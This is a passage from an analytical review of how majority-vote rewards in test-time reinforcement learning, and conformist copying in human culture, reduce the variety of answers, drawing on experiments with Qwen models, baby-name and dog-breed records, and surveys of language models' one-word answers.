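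Test-time reinforcement learning gives minority answers less protection than the table suggests, because it rewards every response that matches the label. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that answer *i* wins the vote. If each update is small, the idealised rule of He and colleagues gives an expected change in the answer's share of about

*p*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − Σ*p*ⱼ*w*ⱼ)/β.

With one sample per vote, *w*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, and the expression becomes the conformist formula of Denton and colleagues with *D* = 1/β. Rewarding agreement is therefore conformist even when the label is a single random answer. Noise in the vote weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of an answer that starts at 40% falls five times as fast with unlimited samples per vote as with one.

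Experiments give only indirect evidence on the effect of the number of votes. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts for a small mathematics model on 83 competition problems. With more rollouts, both the pseudo-labels and the improvement were steadier, as expected when vote noise falls. The researchers did not report separate results for questions where the correct answer began in the minority, so the comparison does not test whether larger votes removed correct answers.

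He et al. found that accuracy collapsed sooner with 32 rollouts than with fewer. This fits the prediction that vote noise slows the loss of rare outputs, but more rollouts also gave each update more responses to learn from.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues recorded a clear case of population-majority bias when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, yet agreement among the model's responses rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

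Only 0.8% of the model's responses were correct before training, so it had few correct answers to lose. The run shows that a model's answers can come to agree almost completely without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence about how many correct answers majority selection can remove.

The same model lost far more on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions, where standard majority rewards cut its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Majority selection alone may not explain this fall, because a variant by Wang and colleagues that also takes its labels from the model's own answers raised accuracy to 45.3%. The variant changes the training algorithm and several other details, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference prevented the loss.

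Both experiments also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9, which favoured common tokens before any vote took place.

### Lost answers and lost ways of reasoning

A model that gives fewer different final answers may still reach them in many ways, so variety in answers and variety in reasoning need separate measures. For final answers, researchers often compare the accuracy of a single response with the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. If single-response accuracy rises while that chance falls, training has made some correct answers harder to obtain.

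Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, used both measures to compare plain majority rewards with their own method, EVOL-RL, which also rewards novelty. The models in the table trained on AIME 2024 problems without the answers. AIME 2025 tests them on new problems. Each cell gives the accuracy of a single response, then the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct.

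| Model | Test | Before training | Majority reward | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 10.0% / 32.4% | 16.7% / 16.7% | 20.6% / 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5% / 30.0% | 4.6% / 18.5% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 12.0% / 39.4% | 20.0% / 20.0% | 25.4% / 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 8.2% / 30.8% | 11.4% / 25.4% | 16.5% / 34.7% |

After training with majority rewards, both models scored the same on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem as with 16, so each model was either always right or always wrong on each problem. Training had removed correct minority answers along with wrong ones, and the number of problems the smaller model could solve in 16 attempts fell from about ten of 30 to five.

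Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one minority response was correct when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with majority rewards and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. However, the set of questions with a wrong majority can change during training. If the model corrects the easier ones, the remaining questions will be harder, and the share could fall for that reason alone.

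Models can lose varied reasoning even though every response with the winning answer earns the same reward. The idealised update preserves the relative probabilities of these responses, so a rare proof and a common one should keep the same ratio if both reach that answer. But a type of reasoning that reaches the majority answer more reliably will gain on the others, even if it started out rare. Finite samples can also remove one of several equally rewarded methods by chance, and the learner may favour some methods over others.

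Responses became shorter and less varied under majority rewards. Shorter responses don't necessarily use fewer methods, since a model may just ramble less. To test this more directly, Zhou and colleagues asked a larger model whether pairs of correct solutions used the same mathematical approach. With EVOL-RL, the share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% afterwards. This evidence is limited because it comes from only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, and there are no matching figures for plain majority rewards.

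### What the remedies suggest about the cause

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but also rewards novelty. Responses with the majority answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and those with a minority answer earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a response earns more if its reasoning differs from that of other responses. Novelty can therefore reduce the penalty for a minority answer, but it cannot raise that answer's reward above a majority answer's.

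The method also rewards uncertainty in the choice of tokens (higher entropy) and relaxes a limit on how far a single update can raise a response's probability. The looser limit helps rare responses with high scores.

Zhou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. When the model trained on MATH-500, its chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in 16 attempts was 43.2% with the full method. This fell to 27.0% without the novelty reward, about the same as with plain majority rewards, and to 38.5% without the entropy control. When the model trained on AIME 2024 and was tested on AIME 2025, removing the entropy control had the larger effect, lowering the figure from 42.0% to 27.8%, while removing the novelty reward lowered it to 37.4%.

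Every version used a majority vote, so the vote alone did not determine how much variety the model lost. When Zhou and colleagues added the three controls to ordinary training with known correct answers, the chance of success in 16 attempts rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 9.0 points on AIME 2025. That experiment had no majority vote, so part of EVOL-RL's benefit probably comes from reducing a loss of variety that occurs in reinforcement learning more generally.

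Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) obtained weaker results with EVOL-RL in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. On all four models they tested, EVOL-RL's average accuracy was slightly below that of plain majority rewards. Its answers also showed low variety, and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts fell clearly. The benefit of the novelty reward may therefore depend on the training set-up.

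The paper's own method collects votes from many slightly altered copies of the model, taking one response from each, and discards groups that agree almost completely. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 59.3% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 54.8% for plain majority rewards and 50.5% before training. The method still rewards the majority answer, so the gain cannot come from abandoning majority selection.

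*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses selective labelling, training on a question only when between 12.5% and 87.5% of responses agree with the pseudo-label. In principle, training on a question therefore stops before its last minority answers disappear, although training on other questions may still remove them. The model also paraphrases each question, and votes are pooled across the paraphrases. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% before training, 26.7% with majority rewards and 36.7% with the *TTVS* method. These figures do not separate the effect of the agreement limits from that of the paraphrases.

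Wang and colleagues instead update the model more cautiously when agreement among its answers is weak. Their method equalled or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but in two of those 24, including the AIME 2025 run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every method collapsed. Agreement is a poor warning of population-majority bias because a model's sampled answers can agree and still be wrong.

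Confidence has the same weakness, because it comes from the model whose errors it is supposed to detect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measures the model's confidence at each token by averaging −log *P* over its *k* most likely tokens. With *k* = 2, the measure is 0.69 if the two tokens have equal probabilities and 2.31 if they have 99% and 1%. Such a measure can distinguish a majority answer given with low confidence from one given with high confidence. He and colleagues compared a majority reward with four confidence-based rewards, and all five eventually failed. Some of the confidence rewards made the model produce very short answers or repeat itself.

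He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its own work on arithmetic puzzles, where it is hard to find an expression that equals a target number but easy to check one. Accuracy kept rising, even though the model initially learned to exploit errors in its own checking. The reward depended on the model's judgement of the expression, so a rare correct solution could earn it without matching the majority.

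### A simulated crowd with no outside check

Gilestro simulated what happens when agreement is the only standard of success. The simulation evolved 60 agents for 80 generations. Each agent had 12 adjustable traits, and its true performance depended on how those traits combined. In the full version, selection depended partly on true performance and partly on agreement with the population.

When Gilestro removed true performance from the score, the agents settled on a wrong consensus. Mutation, trait exchange between agents and a mechanism for preserving diversity were still in place but did not correct the error. Gilestro acknowledges that the design guarantees this failure, because a rule that rewards only agreement will produce agreement. The simulation illustrates majority selection without an outside check, but it cannot show how often language models would reach a wrong consensus.

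### The case for dropping minority answers

Defenders of the method can reply that it is supposed to remove minority answers. If a problem has one correct answer and the model gives it 40% of the time, the other 60% of its responses are errors. Perfect training would remove them all, leaving no variety in the final answers, so a fall in variety is not in itself evidence of harm.

The results of Zuo and colleagues support this defence. On MATH-500, majority rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as rewards based on the true answers. In their experiments, majority-vote accuracy rose during training along with the accuracy of single responses.

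The trade-off depends on the model and on how people will use it. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, its accuracy on those problems rose from 67.4% to 79.3%, but its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%. Someone who asks once would prefer the trained model, but someone who can generate many answers and check them reliably might prefer the original. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from 63.6% to 85.7% and the chance of success in 16 attempts rising from 91.5% to 91.9%.

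The defence is weaker when the majority is often wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards all the information in minority responses, which may include the correct answer to a complex problem. Once training has made that answer too rare to appear in the samples, later rounds cannot easily recover it.

It also does not apply to questions with several correct answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind still use frequency to choose or weight their labels, and it studies how to estimate correctness while preserving different solutions. If a question has three correct answers, training on a single majority label penalises the other two. For a request such as "name a musical instrument", this would penalise "oboe" only because it is a rare answer.

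## What records of human culture and of deployed models can show

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled at least part of the training loop. For human culture and commercial language models, they usually have only a record of how common each variant was. Archaeologists and anthropologists have argued since the 1990s about whether they can infer the copying rule from such a record.

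### Names, pots and patents

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, compared three cultural records with a simulation of neutral drift, in which individuals copy variants without bias and occasionally invent new ones. Over 1,000 generations, a few variants became very common and most stayed rare. The number of variants at each level of popularity came close to a power law, falling by the same factor each time popularity doubled.

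First names in a sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 US census followed this pattern closely. With each doubling of popularity, the number of names fell by a factor of about 3.8 for women and 3.3 for men. In the simulations, more invention made the decline steeper. The sample had 4,275 female names and 1,219 male names, which implied a difference of 0.13 between the two power-law exponents. The actual difference was 0.14 in data on baby names by decade, but 0.20 in the census itself.

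The other two records fitted the model less well. Decorative motifs on 7,000-year-old pots from a German valley also followed power laws, but the smaller settlements did not have the lower exponents it predicted. Bentley and colleagues suggest that potters throughout the valley copied one another and so formed a single population. For US patents, the number of citations fell so steeply with popularity that the simulation could not reproduce the decline, perhaps because the law requires applicants to cite relevant patents.

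The paper concludes that many cultural choices are value-neutral. It also warns that geneticists have often struggled to distinguish neutral models from models with selection.

### Different copying rules with similar results

Mesoudi and Lycett (2009) simulated other copying rules in *Random copying, frequency-dependent copying and culture change* to see whether they would leave a different pattern than random copying. Active conformity left a different pattern because the popular variants took over. A preference for rare variants produced an excess of variants with intermediate frequencies. But when copiers merely ignored some variants because of their frequency, the result was close to the power law of random copying. Top-k and top-p sampling work in a similar way, so this kind of selection could be mistaken for neutral drift.

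Rare variants can show a difference that is not visible in common ones. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) used an unusually complete record of every baby name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013. They derived how many names should have *k* bearers over a long period of neutral copying. This number falls in proportion to *k*^(−3/2), then drops much faster beyond a point set by the rate at which new names are invented.

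Their estimate of that rate is the number of distinct names divided by the number of births. It was 5% for girls, which puts the drop at roughly 360 bearers. The real record had more names above that range than neutral copying predicts, and too few moderately popular names relative to names that occurred only once.

A simulation in which new names started at a disadvantage fitted better. The disadvantage disappeared soon after a name was copied. O'Dwyer and Kandler do not conclude that parents dislike names for being new, since most new names might be unattractive for other reasons.

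They then deleted rare names from the record, as is done in many published datasets. Without names that had fewer than five bearers over the whole period, the record looked neutral. When they instead removed a name only from the years in which fewer than five babies received it, the record seemed to show a preference for *new* names. The same births therefore supported three different conclusions. A survey that kept only a model's most common answers could mislead in the same way.

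### Frequencies over time

*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* argues that changes over time are better evidence of the copying process than the mix of variants at one moment. For example, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found in *You Name It* that the rise and fall of first names was almost entirely deterministic, even though the overall distribution of names resembled what neutral drift would produce.

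*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) estimated how a baby name's growth rate depends on its current frequency. The expected rate is the same at every frequency under neutral drift and rises with frequency under conformity. In US records covering 245 million people, growth was lower for more common names. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6% a year. France, Norway and the Netherlands showed a similar pattern. Parents were therefore anti-conformist on average, which tends to preserve variety.

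This result and the disadvantage for new names in South Australia can both hold, because the two studies cover different ranges of name frequency. The US analysis left out names given in fewer than one in 10,000 births, where most new names start. New names may rarely be given to a second child, but those that become established may still grow more common.

The same method overturned an earlier conclusion about dog breeds. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) had found that neutral drift explained 50 years of changes in US breed popularity, apart from large shifts in certain breeds. Newberry and Plotkin used registrations of over 50 million dogs from 1926 to 2005 and found that the rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average while the most common slowly declined.

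Even this does not prove that owners respond to how common a breed is. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced the pattern in a simulation where each new breed is slightly more attractive than the last. The simulated buyers respond only to novelty, but they appear to respond to how common a breed is because new breeds are rare and old ones have had time to become common. A record of language models could be confounded in the same way if common answers also happened to be older, safer or more correct.

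The direction of copying can also change within one record. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, analyzed the names of all 265 popes in order. A new pope can copy any earlier pope's name, so the list resembles a training pool that accumulates data. They tested the list as it stood after each pope from the 44th onwards. Of these 222 tests, 83 were compatible with random copying and 139 indicated conformity, but the tests are far from independent because the lists overlap heavily.

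For recent centuries, conformity exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fitted the list of papal names, equivalent to temperatures of 0.9 and 0.8. But popes elected between 1057 and 1256 chose rare names more often than random copying predicts. Lappo and Rosenberg suggest that these popes may have wanted to distance themselves from a period dominated by popes called John and Benedict. A single exponent for the whole list would miss this reversal and misdescribe the early popes, who kept their birth names.

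### Measuring conformity in people

The conformist formula gives an S-shaped curve for the chance of adopting a variant against its frequency, so researchers have looked for such curves in groups of people and animals. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, showed by simulation that the curve can also appear without conformity, for example when individuals prefer one variant for its own sake or copy only certain members of the group.

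Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) disagreed with Acerbi and colleagues in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. According to Denton and colleagues, Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations with different and possibly more realistic assumptions. A preference for one variant no longer produced a sigmoidal curve, and copying a subset of the group produced only a slight one. Acerbi and colleagues stood by their original finding in a 2018 reply, though they later corrected an error in an argument about the time window. The strength of the curve as evidence of conformist transmission therefore depends on what else one assumes about the population.

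Laboratory experiments avoid much of this difficulty because the researchers decide what each participant sees. In experiments that Denton and colleagues review, people conformed to the answers of others when judging whether two rotated shapes were the same. When children judged which of two arrays had more dots, older children conformed but young ones went against the majority.

In another experiment, participants chose the longest of two to six lines, and conformity was stronger when there were more lines. Studies with only two options may therefore underestimate conformity.

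Group averages can hide differences between people. If half the participants follow a 60% majority 75% of the time and the other half follow it 45% of the time, the average is 60% and looks like unbiased copying. Conformity in a visual task also doesn't imply conformity in choosing names, where the US records suggest the opposite.

### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", and told them to reply in one word. Each model answered almost every question eight times, each in a new conversation. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. "Oak" accounted for 95% of trees and "hammer" for 95% of tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

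Parikh scores each model by how improbable its answers are among those of all the other models. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely on average. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had the highest, 5.30. The paper calls a low score "conformity", but a low score indicates agreement between models, not disproportionate copying of a common answer.

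Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published records of the first answer people gave, mostly from US undergraduates around 2004. The most common answer had a larger share among models in 18 of the 20, averaging 69% compared with 36% among people. Some individual answers differed much more.

| Answer | Share of people's first answers | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|
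| Oak, as a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| United States, as a country | 66% | 0.2% |

The last row does not fit a simple conformist account, because the most common human answer almost disappeared. In 14 categories with full human data, Parikh also gave each model one vote for its most frequent answer, and the winning answer matched the students' top answer in only five. Conformist copying of the students' answers would have kept their top answer first in all 14. Either the training text has different majorities from the students' answers, or something other than frequency favoured the models' choices.

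Word frequency does not explain the models' choices either. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a top answer that was also the most common English word among the answers given. But a word that is rare overall can still be a common answer to a particular question, so this comparison does not rule out majority selection.

Longer answers are harder to compare. Parikh describes a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, which used 26,000 open-ended queries. Each model repeated itself, and different models gave similar answers. The models that developers use to score outputs gave higher scores to the most typical responses, so selection by an outside score would become majority selection.

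Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2026 and found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers counted as similar under the original threshold. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter test.

### Why agreement does not show recursive loss

Suppose human text gives one of two answers 70% of the time and a deployed model gives it 95% of the time. Twelve generations at a temperature of 0.9 would produce this change, as would one generation at 0.29. One round of preference tuning (training on people's judgements of outputs) could also do it by adding 2.1 to the answer's log-odds. Under neutral drift, about 74% of chains that start at 70% eventually reach 95%. The final frequency alone therefore can't identify which process caused the change.

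Shared training data can also make models agree without any loss of variety. If two models reproduce the original mix of piano, guitar and oboe exactly, their answers match 48.5% of the time, as would the answers of two people from the same population. Shared data alone cannot explain why the models' answers are more concentrated than those in their training text, but for most commercial models nobody knows the true mix in that text.

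Parikh traced part of the concentration to a single training stage in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored 5.88 bits. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the score to 2.44, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 2.15. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

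To separate the two effects, Parikh compared the probabilities the model gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base model already ranked first the answer most popular among the 105 models in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the most popular answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This resembles sharpening, and it happened in a single stage of training.

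Recursive training may still have contributed. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, whereas the fine-tuned model did in 27 of 198. The fine-tuning data include conversations with an imaginary random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Another model wrote the tool's output, so OLMo may have inherited that model's tendency to produce the word. Parikh notes that this is a correlation, and only training without those examples could test it.

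Server settings make attribution even harder. Parikh requested a temperature of 1 and then repeated the survey at 0, but 47 of the 105 services showed no drop in variety. Where the setting did work, the effect could be large. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits, moving it from one of the most unusual models to the most typical. Reasoning before the answer also lowered the average score, from 2.10 to 1.54 bits among 25 models that let users turn it off.

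Successive releases do not show a steady loss. In six major model families, later releases tended to give more typical answers, but the trend was no longer significant after Parikh separated small models from large ones. DeepSeek v3.2 descends from the same base as the earlier v3-0324 but gave much more varied answers. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, and v3.2 did so in only seven. Successive releases are also generations of recursive training only if later models are trained on the output of earlier ones, and developers seldom disclose how much of the training data comes from earlier models.

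### New habits in published text

Text written by people also records change. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper on language models and linguistic diversity, relies mainly on a study of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for its evidence from recent publications. The study found that after chatbots became public, the use of words such as "delve", "crucial" and "significant" in abstracts rose sharply, by more than the use of pandemic-related vocabulary had.

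The timing of the vocabulary change in scientific abstracts makes chatbot use a likely cause, but it does not show that recursive training played a part. Scientists who write with a chatbot can change the vocabulary of abstracts before any model trains on them. The words that became more frequent were not necessarily the most common alternatives, so a fixed chatbot bias toward those words would explain the increase just as well as majority selection would.

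A rise in favoured words is also much easier to detect than a loss of rare ones. Suppose chatbots write 10% of abstracts and use a certain word 20 times as often as people do. The word's overall frequency then almost triples. If the chatbots never use some rare word, its frequency falls by only 10%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The decline might become obvious only once chatbots wrote most abstracts.

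Machine translation offers more direct evidence of loss. In earlier experiments that Vanmassenhove describes, translation systems disproportionately translated "president" into French as the masculine *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. The bias towards the common form suggests majority selection or learner bias, but sampling noise could also remove a form this rare. The bias appears in a single generation, while the feminine plural disappears only after several, so the two effects may have different causes.

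Academic vocabulary was already changing before chatbots, and the pattern differed between fields. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* found continual turnover of keywords in the social science literatures it examined, which is consistent with random copying. In the physical science literatures, the most common keywords became fixed. A study of chatbots' influence would therefore need a baseline from before chatbots for each field.

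### Records that could identify the mechanism

Repeated measurements are useful only if the questions stay the same. When Parikh asked models for "a gemstone", 30% of answers were "diamond". When he asked a smaller group of models for "a precious stone", 88% were. Someone who changed the wording between two surveys could mistake the difference for a collapse in variety.

The surveys also need many more answers to measure rare ones. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time is missing from 66% of sets of eight answers. One generation at a temperature of 0.9 would reduce its frequency from 5% to 3.7%. For that difference to be three times its standard error, researchers would need about 4,400 answers at each date. They could spread these answers over many questions, using one half of the first survey to choose the rare answers and the other half to measure their starting frequency.

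Researchers need to keep every rare answer, including those that appear only once. They also need to record the total number of answers, because larger collections of text contain more distinct words. A drop from 10,000 distinct words one year to 9,000 the next is weak evidence of loss if the second collection is smaller.

To estimate the expected sampling noise, researchers need to know how many training examples each generation has, how many of those are copies, and how many come from earlier models rather than people.

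The record should include the temperature, any truncation and whether the model reasoned before answering, both for the survey and for the text that later models trained on. If the developer releases the weights, researchers can calculate the probability of a rare answer directly instead of waiting for it to appear. For closed models, they have to save the answers before the company withdraws the model.
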